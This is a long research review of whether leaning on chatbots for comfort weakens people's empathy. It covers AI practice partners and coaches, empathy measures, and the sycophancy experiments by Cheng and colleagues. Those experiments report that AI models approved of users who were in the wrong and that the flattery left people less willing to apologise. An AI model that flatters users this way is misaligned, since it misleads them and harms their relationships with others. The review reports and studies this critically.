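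A fourteen-year-old who sends every upset friend a chatbot's reply may likewise never learn to write his own comforting messages, even though the ones he sends will look fine. He would be better off writing a reply first, then asking the chatbot what he might have missed about his friend's feelings.

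## Practising empathy with an AI partner

A chatbot can also play the upset friend. The fourteen-year-old could ask one to act like a classmate whose parents are splitting up, try to comfort it, and then ask how he did. If this works, AI could replace some of the practice it takes away, which would count against P4, the premise that nothing makes up for the lost practice.

Using AI for emotional support doesn't ordinarily give people practice at empathy, because they are the ones being comforted. That practice would have to come from a different kind of use, which researchers have recently begun to test.

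### Trainee counsellors with and without feedback

Louie and colleagues recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain who had less than a year's counselling experience. Most had studied psychology, social work, nursing or counselling. In a 75-minute session, each participant exchanged typed messages with three patients simulated by the language model GPT-4o, using descriptions that experienced counsellors had helped write. The first was a man who felt alone after the holidays, the second a veteran who wanted to see his children again, and the third a young adult whose parents favoured her sibling.

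The first and third conversations were ten-minute tests. The second was 20 minutes of practice, during which a randomly chosen half of the trainees could read AI feedback on each reply after sending it. The feedback explained what was good or missing and suggested a better reply. The other half practised without feedback. Software then calculated the share of each trainee's replies that used a skill well or badly.

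| Change from first to third conversation, in percentage points | Practice only | Practice with feedback | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 |
| Replies that reflected the patient's words well | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
| Replies with good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
| Replies with poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

Without feedback, trainees showed strong empathy in about one fewer reply out of every ten. The rise in the feedback group could have been due to chance, but the gap between the groups was too large for chance to explain.

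Louie and colleagues report these results as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. In the practice-only group, d was −0.52, so the average fall in empathy was about half as large as the typical variation in change between trainees. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly three in ten trainees in this group still improved. For the gap between the groups, d was 0.72, so the average trainee with feedback had a better change in empathy than about 76% of those without it.

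Louie and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall. First, trainees may have learned from how the patients reacted. The patients resisted advice, so both groups gave less bad advice. But the patients responded the same way to empathic and cold replies, so trainees without feedback had little reason to keep trying to be empathic. Second, the third patient was less forthcoming, which may have led trainees to ask for information instead of responding to feelings.

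The first explanation implies that an unresponsive partner can teach people that empathy is pointless, while the second implies only that the final test was harder. The experiment can't distinguish between them because everyone met the patients in the same order. The gap between the groups is more reliable, since both faced the same final patient.

Participants in the practice-only group also became more confident in their listening skills while their empathy fell. Someone who rehearses alone with a chatbot could therefore become less empathetic while believing they had improved.

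### A coach for the general public

Kumar and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, Lend an Ear, described in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*. Their 968 participants resembled the American adult population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each had three typed conversations of about four minutes with GPT-4o, which played someone facing a hardship such as a lost job, a missed promotion or a parent's death.

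A language model scored each conversation for six behaviours. Three count in a person's favour:

- encouraging the other person to say more
- validating their emotions
- showing that one has understood

The other three count against:

- giving advice nobody asked for
- turning the conversation to oneself
- dismissing the other person's emotions

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, which differed in what happened between conversations. The control group went straight to the next conversation. A second group watched two short videos in which a human expert explained how to comfort a friend. A third got written feedback from an AI coach that had the transcript and could answer questions, and a fourth got both the videos and the coach.

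| Group | Effect on overall score (standard deviations) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 | 26.3% | 0.4% |

The last two columns show how many people's scores changed by more than measurement error would easily explain. Fewer than a quarter of the people with only the AI coach met that threshold, even though their average gain was large. A four-minute conversation is a rough measurement, so a person's score had to change a lot to count.

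The AI coach improved all six behaviours. One of the participants who improved most began by telling a woman whose mother had cancer to take leave from work and visit her. By the third conversation, this participant was asking a grieving son, "what is your fondest memory of him?" But the participant still tried to cheer him up at the end, telling him that his father wouldn't want him to feel sad.

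The videos lasted only 92 seconds in total and contained no personal feedback, yet their effect was more than half as large as the coach's. They reduced unwanted advice by just as much. The first video told people to help a friend talk rather than try to cheer them up. The coach may therefore have worked partly by correcting people's idea of what they were supposed to do, which takes much less time than building a skill. This fits the trials of doctors' training, in which courses that explained empathy did better than courses that didn't.

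### Feeling empathy and showing it

Before the conversations, participants rated how empathic they were and how readily they caught other people's emotions. One item asked whether they would feel pain in their own leg if a film character injured a leg. These ratings explained at most 0.4% of the differences in how empathically people wrote.

People were no better at judging a conversation they had just finished. Afterwards, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the scoring model put only 9% at an effective level. The model may have been too strict, but if people had known how well they were doing, those who rated themselves higher would still have tended to score higher. The researchers compared the model's scores with people's answers to three of the four questions asked about each conversation, and the answers to each explained less than 3% of the differences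 in scores.

Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel for someone but don't know how to show it. A father who aches for his daughter but says only "that's tough" would be an example. Still, the evidence about feelings comes entirely from self-ratings, which are also poor guides to how well people read others' emotions. Some participants may have felt little for a chatbot playing a part, even if they feel for their friends.

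If the effect is real, AI coaching could restore people's ability to express empathy without changing how much they feel. People would also struggle to notice their own decline. A man who had let chatbots write his condolence notes for ten years could feel as much sympathy as ever and assume that his own notes would still show it.

### Why practice alone had different results

Without feedback, empathy fell in the counselling experiment but barely changed in Lend an Ear, where the control group changed by no more than 0.04 standard deviations on any of the six behaviours. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

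The order of the conversations is probably the most important difference between the two studies. Kumar and colleagues randomised the order, so a difficult partner was as likely to come first as last. Louie and colleagues always put the least forthcoming patient last, which could have lowered the final scores even if nobody's skill had changed.

The partners also behaved differently. In Lend an Ear, they acted like people who wanted someone to listen, and volunteered their feelings. The simulated patients in the counselling experiment had instructions to be reluctant to open up and to doubt encouraging words. Many people in distress are like that, but a trainee whose kind words are met with doubt may conclude that kindness doesn't work.

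Tiredness may have contributed too. In the HAILEY trial, Sharma and colleagues found that empathy dropped in the last five of ten replies, both with and without AI suggestions. The trainee counsellors spent 40 minutes in conversation, compared with about 12 minutes for people in Lend an Ear.

So the counselling experiment is weak evidence that repetition makes people worse. But repetition alone didn't make people more empathic on average in either experiment, which matches the finding that therapists' results barely change with years of experience. Participants practised for only 12 or 40 minutes, though, and people may need far longer to learn from a partner's reactions.

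A friend's reactions can supply some of the feedback that these simulated partners lacked. Other simulated patients often lack it too. *EmoPatient* (2026), which introduces a simulated patient for palliative care training, notes that most existing systems treat changes in the patient's emotions as a side issue. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts criticised a simulated client for being too agreeable to give people much practice at setting boundaries or repairing a conversation that had gone wrong.

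*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes virtual patients designed to adapt their behaviour, along with a system that scores the trainee's empathy. Louie and colleagues doubt that a responsive patient would be enough. In their study, trainees learned from the patients' resistance to stop giving bad advice, but only the group given feedback learned what to do instead.

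### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4o was the partner, the coach and the judge in Lend an Ear. The coach taught the same six behaviours that the judge scored, so people could have learned to get higher scores from a language model without becoming any better at comforting a person. The counselling experiment has a similar weakness, because the software that gave feedback and the software that scored the replies were trained on the same collection of expert comments.

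Kumar and colleagues checked their scores by showing 150 people pairs of conversations and asking which would make someone feel more heard. When the scores differed by one point, people chose the higher-scored conversation 51% of the time, which is about chance. That rose to 73% when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten.

The scores therefore measure something people recognise, at least when the difference is large. The AI coach raised the average score by about 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues say that an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the figures above suggest closer to 60%. The raters were also onlookers rather than people in distress.

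Coached people rarely repeated the coach's suggested phrases in full. Of the conversations that followed coaching without videos, 1.3% contained a full suggested phrase and about a quarter contained a shorter fragment, such as "it sounds like". Coached people's messages also remained far more varied than those of language models given the same task.

Louie and colleagues checked their software against 779 replies that experts had labelled, 370 of them from their own experiment. On those 370, pairs of experts agreed on whether a reply showed strong empathy roughly 79% of the time. The software matched the experts' labels on all 779 about 81% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare groups, but not to judge whether a particular reply from one trainee was empathetic.

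### Tests with human partners

A better test is whether people who practise with AI become more empathic towards a human. *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 clinicians and students. Half, chosen at random, spent 30 minutes talking aloud to SOPHIE, an animated AI patient with incurable lung cancer, and received automated feedback. The others spent the same time reading about the same communication skills. Everyone had a video call with a human actor playing a cancer patient before and after this training. The actor scored each call, and so did four people who watched the recordings without knowing who had trained with SOPHIE or which call came first.

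On a scale from 0 to 1, empathy rose from 0.51 to 0.65 in the SOPHIE group and from 0.58 to 0.65 in the reading group. Haut and colleagues conclude that SOPHIE improved empathy more, and the difference in gains was statistically significant. But the SOPHIE group started lower and both groups ended at the same score, so some of its extra gain might have happened anyway. Half an hour with SOPHIE may have done no more for empathy than half an hour of reading. The overall communication scores were also close at the end, at 0.67 and 0.65.

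Talking aloud is closer to ordinary comforting than typing is, but SOPHIE worked only from a transcript, so it would not detect a trainee saying the right words in a bored voice.

A longer trial found no clear benefit. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 50 British medical students to their normal course, either alone or with three months of access to SimPatient, a chatbot that plays patients. The researchers asked the SimPatient group to complete at least ten 20-minute sessions. Examiners scored all the students' communication in two practical exams a year apart, the second at the end of the three months.

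The SimPatient group improved by an estimated 4.4 points more, but the plausible range ran from 13.6 points worse to 22.4 points better. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect or a harmful one. The exam also covered communication in general, and the two years' exams were not equally difficult.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the chatbot gave students too few emotional cues to respond to. It was instructed to be reluctant to volunteer information, much like the patients in the counselling experiment, and only later versions had the engine that assesses learners' performance. Students who used it may have practised extracting facts more than responding to fear.

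MPathic-VR, a simulation that predates modern chatbots, did better. Medical students who trained with it showed more empathic communication in a practical exam than a control group did, according to *A scoping review on the use of virtual patients for enhancing empathy*. The MPathic-VR study had 206 students, many more than the newer trials, so it is the most encouraging sign that practice with a virtual person can carry over beyond the simulation.

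Human practice partners may still be better. *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) compared a talking AI patient with human actors. Wang and colleagues report that the 378 students felt they had improved after both kinds of practice, but less after practising with the AI.

Such self-ratings are weak evidence either way, since the trainee counsellors without feedback gained confidence as their empathy fell. *Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot* (Müller, Lemberg and colleagues, 2026) found that 162 students felt better prepared for a difficult consultation after a single AI conversation with feedback, by about one point on a ten-point scale, but the study had no control group. A systematic review, *Artificial intelligence for affective-domain development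 in healthcare professions education*, found that AI tools helped most with rehearsal and confidence, and that the evidence on empathy was less convincing.

No published study appears to have retested people's empathy months after they stopped practising with AI. Haut and colleagues ran their final test the same day as the practice, and the other two main experiments ended within about an hour. Counsellors trained by people lost up to two-fifths of their gains within months when they had no further coaching, and there is no obvious reason why gains from a 20-minute chatbot session should last longer.

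Evidence about real relationships is missing too. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of dental education, found no study that followed learners from AI practice to real patients. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that Lend an Ear covers strangers and colleagues rather than spouses or close friends. Comforting a friend often depends on knowing things about her that a simulated stranger can't teach, such as that she hates being hugged or that she said the same thing about her last job.

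### Whether being comforted teaches people to comfort

People who confide in AI read many supportive messages, and perhaps they learn from these examples how to write their own. This would be the most useful way to compensate for any loss of empathy, because it would need no training programme and would reach the people who rely on AI most.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether relying on AI for emotional support weakens people's own empathy. Such a study would randomly assign people to receive AI support for their own troubles, then ask them to comfort someone else without help. The existing evidence is about related questions.

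The closest evidence comes from the counselling experiment by Louie and colleagues. Trainees who saw more examples of strongly empathic replies in their feedback later showed more empathy themselves, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The examples weren't linked to similar gains in reflections or questions. But the researchers didn't randomise how many good examples each trainee saw, and every example was an improved version of something the trainee had just written, with an explanation. Someone who reads a chatbot's sympathetic reply after a bad day has no reply of their own to compare it with, and is probably thinking about their day rather than how the reply was written.

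The cover-letter experiments showed that people learn from AI examples in other kinds of writing, but the participants were trying to write a cover letter at the time.

*How Human is AI?* (2026) shows that habits from AI conversations can carry over to people. Participants either praised ChatGPT or blamed it for poor work, then wrote an email to a subordinate who had made a mistake. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more negative emails. They carried over how they had treated the chatbot, though, not anything it had taught them.

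Even if people do learn by example, they may learn the wrong things. Kumar and colleagues had four language models take the comforter's role in Lend an Ear. GPT-4o scored well for validating emotions, but it typically scored 3 out of 5 for giving unwanted advice, although the same model had coached people not to give any. The other three models, all newer, typically scored 1. All four also used similar phrases and tactics from one conversation to the next. A person who learned from them might comfort people more reliably but sound the same every time.

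### Who would practise

Training can make up for lost practice only if people do it. Müller and colleagues advertised their tool to medical students, who have a professional reason to want it. Of the 1,087 people who opened the website, 215 started talking to the chatbot. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, five of the 22 students given SimPatient didn't complete the study's requirements, despite a £50 voucher.

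A university can require students to practise with AI as part of a course, so P4 looks weakest for future doctors and counsellors. But nobody will assign the student's friend a simulated caller to replace the real one, and if he is like most people in Lend an Ear, he already thinks he is good at empathy.

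## Whether AI users become less empathic toward other people

No published study appears to have measured adults' or adolescents' empathy before and after months of relying on AI for emotional support, but the research spans several fields, so such a study would be easy to miss.

Two studies came fairly close to testing whether AI users become less empathic. *SENSE-7* (2025) gave participants two questionnaires about their own empathy and then randomly assigned them to one of four AI agents. The exit survey covered their experience of the study and their perceptions of empathy, but didn't measure their own empathy again.

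*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tracked how empathic the AI seemed to users, how dependent on it they became and how they related to people. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that users grew more attached to the AI and found it more empathic, while their relationships with people largely held up. That is mildly reassuring, but friendships can last even when people get worse at comforting their friends.

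Most of the other experiments test something narrower, which is whether a brief encounter with AI changes how people judge or treat someone else.

### Flattery and apologies

Suppose the student forgets his friend's birthday dinner and asks a chatbot whether he should apologise. The chatbot might tell him that he has been under a lot of pressure and did nothing wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

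In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often AI models approve of users' actions. They gave 11 models requests for advice, descriptions of harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Across all the material, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests took place between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so current models may behave differently.

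The human baseline is also open to question. In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University challenged the use of highly rated online comments and expert answers. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. But those workers are strangers too, and a friend might take the student's side almost as readily as a chatbot does.

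The researchers then ran three experiments on how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the forum, such as one over household chores, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, people recalled a dispute of their own, such as a time they had left someone out, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the AI to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

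Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows how much the flattered group's average differed from the other group's on these seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
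| Imagined dispute; reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute; reply labelled as coming from AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own dispute; live chat with AI | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person involved. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. These messages are better evidence than ratings because participants had to decide what to say, although nobody received them.

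The effect was much smaller when people discussed their own disputes, perhaps because they knew more about what had happened than the AI did. It is also unclear how much of that half-point gap comes from flattery, because the other group talked to an AI that told them they had behaved badly, and this criticism may have made them more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

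It is also unclear whether everyone in the third experiment owed an apology. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes and assigned the AI's verdict at random, regardless of what the person had done. If a woman was right to turn down her brother's request and feels less guilty after a chatbot agrees with her, she hasn't become less empathic.

Flattery had about the same effect whether participants thought the reply came from AI or from a person. A friend who always takes someone's side could do the same harm. AI may still do more harm overall, because it is always available and people seem to like being flattered. Participants trusted the flattering AI more and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "fair".

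### Seeing the other side

The student would have more trouble making up with his friend if flattery also stopped him from imagining how the friend felt. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. But this finding is about the AI's replies, and the ratings they report don't test how well participants could understand the other person's point of view.

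Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing this in a separate study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who had talked to a flattering AI blamed the other person in a conflict no more than those who had talked to a neutral AI did, and they took that person's perspective just as much.

These results are compatible. The student may know that his friend felt hurt and still not apologise, because the chatbot has persuaded him that he had a good excuse. He would still see his friend's perspective but be less ready to act on it. The two studies also used different comparisons, and a neutral AI may prompt people to think about the other person less than a critical one does.

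The best-supported effect is on how inclined people are to empathize in a single dispute. They are less willing to make amends after an AI flatters them than after it criticizes them. To show a lasting loss of the ability to empathize, researchers could test the same people months later by asking them to work out, without AI help, how someone felt in a new dispute.

In an article from Stanford University (2026), lead author Myra Cheng says she worries that people "will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations". This could happen if people who are often told they are right apologise less and so get less practice at repairing friendships, but her experiments didn't test whether it does. They measured people's sense of being right and their willingness to make amends, so The Next Web overstated the research when it said it showed that flattery "erodes empathy".

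An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some evidence against a lasting change in how people see themselves. Participants talked with an AI about questionable things they had done or were considering, such as refusing to help someone. After three weeks, those with the flattering AI were no less humble about their own opinions than those with the neutral AI, and no more likely to think themselves better than the average person. They showed slight signs of rating themselves more favourably than particular people in their lives, but this could have been due to chance. Three weeks may also be too short for such changes to appear.

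### Whether humanlike machines make people seem less human

AI might also affect empathy by changing how people see each other. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that when a machine seems to have feelings, people start to group it with humans. They still think it has less of a mind than a person, so they lower their view of human minds, bringing it closer to their view of the machine's. Similarly, people who think about a politician in a scandal then trust politicians in general less.

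In Kim and McGill's first experiment, 195 people watched a video of a humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. They expected the dancing robot to seem to have more of an inner life, and participants did attribute more of a mind to it. Participants then considered three proposals that would make workers' lives worse: replacing factory meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their movements with a wristband. Average support was low in both groups but higher among people who had seen the robot dance (3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale).

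Kim and McGill got a similar result with a smart mirror for home workouts. People who read about its encouraging messages supported poor treatment of workers slightly more than people who read about its accurate measurements (2.89 against 2.46). This makes it less likely that the first result was specific to the dancing video, though the same researchers ran both studies.

The explanation is harder to accept than the results. Participants rated the robot's capacity for feeling at only 1.76 out of 7 if it danced and 1.45 if it did parkour. It would be surprising if such a small difference changed how people think about human beings. But Kim and McGill checked several other explanations, including that the dancing robot made people feel threatened or hungry for power, and found no support for them.

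A second experiment measured dehumanisation more directly by asking 451 people how much they saw others as, for example, "mechanical and cold, like a robot". People who had watched the dancing robot gave higher ratings (3.32 against 2.99). But when the description added that the robot had X-ray and infrared vision, people who had watched it dance gave lower ratings (2.83 against 3.16), meaning they saw others as more human. Kim and McGill had predicted this, reasoning that an obviously superhuman machine is harder to group with people and makes people's human qualities stand out.

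It is unclear which result applies to a chatbot, because it consoles people in a humanlike way but also answers in seconds and draws on more knowledge than any friend has. Later experiments in the same paper used systems without bodies, which are more like chatbots. In those experiments, dehumanisation depended on the machine seeming emotionally capable rather than just clever, which is a reason to take the effect seriously for AI that offers comfort.

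Other research suggests that feeling warmly towards a machine can improve how people see one another. In *‘Human-Robot (Fast) Friendship’ as a Tool to Improve Attitudes Towards Robots* (2026), people who befriended a robot trusted it more and felt more sympathy for it. In the paper's second study, that sympathy was linked to better attitudes towards some groups of people other than the participants' own. The link was indirect, so it is weaker evidence than a simple difference in attitudes between people who had befriended the robot and people who hadn't.

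None of these participants spent months confiding in an AI, and neither set of experiments tested how well they could comfort someone. Kim and McGill's results fit best with a small drop in concern for strangers, especially workers people never meet. A video of a robot would not much change how the student sees his friend, because he knows him too well.

### The reports that AI makes people robotic

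In August 2026, news reports said that using AI was making people behave more like machines. The reports were based on a paper in the journal *AI & Society* by Inci Toral-Manson, Selcen Ozturkcan, Jean-Paul Peronard and their co-authors, who study marketing, business and media. The paper proposes the idea of "robotoid humanness". According to the University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, people naturally mirror whoever they are talking to. If a customer service robot copies human behaviour and the customer copies the robot, each could become more like the other.

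The paper sets out a framework that nobody has yet tested in the real world, as Tangermann (2026) notes in the body of *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic*. The university nevertheless says the research "has found" that such robots can reshape how customers see themselves.

The idea that people adapt how they talk to AI has little bearing on empathy so far. It is much less clear that people would talk to their children in short, flat sentences than that they would use them with a customer service bot to get a refund faster. People already speak differently to toddlers, judges and dogs, and they usually switch back afterward.

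### Whether human comfort starts to seem inadequate

A chatbot doesn't get tired, change the subject or bring up its own problems. Turkle and others think that people who get used to this will become less patient with friends who do. If so, people might ask each other for less comfort, and perhaps also offer less.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. People wanted understanding and care much more from someone close to them than from an AI (by 0.77 standard deviations), but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In a second study, 391 people discussed a problem with either a flattering or a neutral AI. The flattering AI did better on understanding and care (by 0.54 standard deviations) and on making people feel valued (by 0.73), but no better on practical advice. Flattery therefore helps AI provide the kind of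 support that people say they mostly want from friends and family.

Using a flattering AI doesn't necessarily make friends and family seem worse. After three weeks, people who used one were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used a neutral AI, but they felt about as understood by the humans in their lives.

The fall in satisfaction was not concentrated among people with few social ties, which suggests that lonely people are not the only ones at risk. But the fall was small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

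| Claim | What researchers have found |
|---|---|
| People expect more from AI after using it | Some users in the study by Chandra and colleagues said so |
| People expect a friend to take more effort after talking to a flattering AI | Yes, slightly more than after a neutral AI |
| People become less satisfied with their social interactions | Yes, slightly, over three weeks of flattering rather than neutral AI |
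| People feel less understood by other people | No reliable difference in the same experiment |
| People become less patient with clumsy sympathy | Apparently untested |
| People comfort others less because their expectations have changed | Apparently untested |

The claim about patience matters most here, and it is still conjecture. A friend who says "at least he had a long life" to someone whose father has died means well but makes things worse. To test the claim, researchers could show that remark to people who had used a chatbot for a few months and to people who hadn't, then compare how willing each group was to talk to the friend again. Asking people how satisfied they are with their social lives in general doesn't measure this kind of patience.

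Frimpong treats the displacement of human empathy, including a sense that human sympathy is inadequate, as an inevitable result of chatbots' shortcomings, but he also writes that these changes are "not yet empirically established". The second statement is safer, since people have long had idealised comfort in novels, films and prayer without obviously giving up on their friends. Chatbots might be different because they reply, but that needs to be tested.

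### What users and the people around them notice

Some people think they already see social skills fading. Between June and August 2025, Milton and colleagues collected written accounts, partly through a newsletter for interns, from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. In the study, published in August 2026, participants said what dependence on AI meant to them, whether they felt dependent, and whether they knew someone who was. Seventy-four said they felt dependent.

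Many described losing an ability. One programmer said their coding skills had begun to "atrophy" after they switched from writing code to reviewing it. Others said they had stopped thinking problems through, or had passed a maths class without learning much.

The reports about social skills came mainly from people describing others, not themselves. One described someone who was "not able to communicate with someone without asking a chatbot what to speak". Another knew someone who couldn't respond to people without asking AI first. A third said a person they knew could no longer process emotions without it. Others thought relationships suffered because people consulted each other less.

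The users were more positive. One used chatbots to help console friends and family, and another said that a chatbot's feedback had made them more sociable and better at communicating. They could be right, or they could be missing a problem that others can see. Both groups might be describing the same habit, since a person who checks a message with a chatbot before sending it can feel they are learning, while a friend waiting for the reply can see them as helpless.

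There are good reasons not to treat these accounts as evidence of lost ability:

- Onlookers see how often someone consults a chatbot, but they rarely see what that person could do without one.
- Someone who was always awkward with people may have turned to chatbots for that reason, and friends may only have noticed the awkwardness once the phone came out.
- The questionnaire asked about dependence, which probably brought bad experiences to mind more readily than good ones.
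- Milton and colleagues quote only people who felt dependent or knew someone who seemed to be, and they don't report how many mentioned social skills.

Self-reports are no more reliable, since people's ratings of their own empathy in Lend an Ear were almost unrelated to how empathically they wrote. Similarly, Milton and colleagues found that people who said they felt dependent on AI mostly disagreed with the statements that existing questionnaires use to detect dependence.

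The sample also provides little evidence about emotional support. Only five of the participants who felt dependent used chatbots for reasons related to companionship. The typical dependent participant somewhat disagreed that they used AI to manage their feelings. These young people mostly feared losing the ability to study, write code and make decisions.

The accounts are more convincing about confidence than about skill, because people can report how confident they feel more reliably than they can judge their own abilities. One dependent participant felt almost "helpless" without a chatbot while knowing, logically, that they could learn new things without one. Low confidence could matter for empathy too, because people in the card experiments by Cameron and colleagues avoided empathy more when they thought they were only average at it. Someone who no longer trusts themselves to say the right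 thing may stop visiting a grieving friend even though they could still offer comfort.

### Adolescents

Adolescents could be at greater risk than any of these participants, but there is less evidence about them. The experiments on flattery and dehumanisation recruited adults, whose average age was usually in the late thirties. A thirteen-year-old may still be learning how to make up after a quarrel, while an adult who skips one apology because a chatbot flattered him has probably made up with people dozens of times before.

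Surveys suggest that turning to AI for support is common. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 Common Sense Media report in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to AI instead of people for "serious conversations". This comes closer to measuring displacement than most survey questions do, because the teenagers were asked about AI taking a person's place. But their answers don't show how often this happened, whether they had anyone suitable to talk to, or how it affected their empathy.

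To find out whether adolescents who use AI become less empathic, researchers would have to follow them for years. The closest longitudinal studies either did not follow adolescents or did not measure empathy. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults about loneliness over a year. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users between September 2024 and May 2026, but studied their well-being and contact with people. Milton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and other researchers that surveyed adolescents more than once, but about AI dependence and mental health. A teenager's mental health can improve or worsen without any change in how well they understand a friend, so even a clear result from that study would not settle the question.

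The results from adults may understate the harm to teenagers if flattery does the most damage while people are learning to admit fault. But they may also overstate it, because most teenagers see the same classmates every day. A fourteen-year-old whose chatbot tells him he was right still has to sit next to his friend at lunch and see that the friend is angry. A boy who is taught at home and has few friends gets less of this correction, so he would be more at risk from the same chatbot.

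It is also too early to tell whether chatbots stop some children from learning to comfort people in the worst case, in which a child grows up taking every quarrel to AI. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when the youngest participants in the study by Milton and colleagues were about 15 and most were already adults. The first group to have chatbots throughout their teens were just turning 13 then, and they will not start turning 18 until late 2027.

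## How to detect a decline

The first people to have had chatbots throughout their teens will soon be old enough to test as adults. Asking them to rate their own empathy would be cheap but could easily miss a decline. Detecting one requires tests of how people behave, and many more participants than most empathy studies recruit.

Researchers also have to decide what they mean by empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026) explains that in health care it usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, without having to share the feelings. A trial that used this definition could find doctors' empathy intact even if they had come to share their patients' feelings less.

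### Questionnaires

The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the questionnaire used to measure the fall and rise in American students' scores, has 28 statements, and people rate how well each one describes them from 0 to 4. It gives separate scores for perspective taking, empathic concern (close to compassion), personal distress in tense situations, and fantasy (how far people enter into the lives of fictional characters). *How does dispositional mindfulness foster prosocial behavior?* quotes one of the perspective-taking items: "Before criticizing somebody, I try to imagine how they would feel."

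A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. Internal consistency is how well the answers to different items agree, and retest reliability is how similar people's scores are when they take the test again. Both normally run from 0 to 1. *Empathy: Assessment Instruments and Psychometric Quality* (Lima and Osório, 2021) reports internal consistency of 0.69 to 0.78 for the four parts of the index. Two studies that retested people after 8 to 12 weeks found retest reliability above 0.76.

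Those figures are good enough for comparing groups, but none of the ten studies of the index in the review checked whether scores change when a person's empathy does. Stable scores could even make a decline harder to detect, because a man who has long thought of himself as soft-hearted will probably still think so after he has stopped ringing his friends.

Self-ratings are also a very poor measure of how well people read others. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* found a negligible link between the two, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1. If the link were equally weak for changes over time, a fall of half a standard deviation in people's real ability would lower their self-ratings by only 0.05 standard deviations.

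Self-ratings may miss a real loss of empathy. People with brain injuries provide a rare test of this. According to *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury*, they consistently report fewer problems with empathy than their friends and family see. But brain injury can damage self-awareness, and there is no reason to think using a chatbot does, so self-ratings may work better for AI users.

The Jefferson Scale, the attitude questionnaire used in most of the studies of medical students, has an internal consistency of about 0.8. Some items are about the doctor's own abilities, such as "It is difficult for me to view things from my patients' perspectives." Others are about beliefs, such as "My patients feel better when their physicians understand their feelings." *Relationship of trainee dentists' self-reported empathy and communication behaviors* lists these items along with one about a good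 sense of humour.

This mixture makes differences between doctors hard to interpret. *Measurement and correlates of empathy among female Japanese physicians* found an average score of 112.9 in specialties such as psychiatry and general paediatrics, and 106.9 in specialties such as surgery and radiology. The surgeons may have been less empathic, or they may have thought empathy matters less to an operation. If a hospital's doctors scored lower after software began answering their patients' messages, they might only have decided that comforting patients should now be left to the software.

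### Tests of reading other people

Empathic accuracy tests measure how well people read others' feelings, without asking them to rate their own empathy. In one version, participants watch videos of people telling personal stories and turn a dial to show how positive or negative they think the speaker feels from moment to moment. Each participant's score is the correlation between their ratings and the speaker's own.

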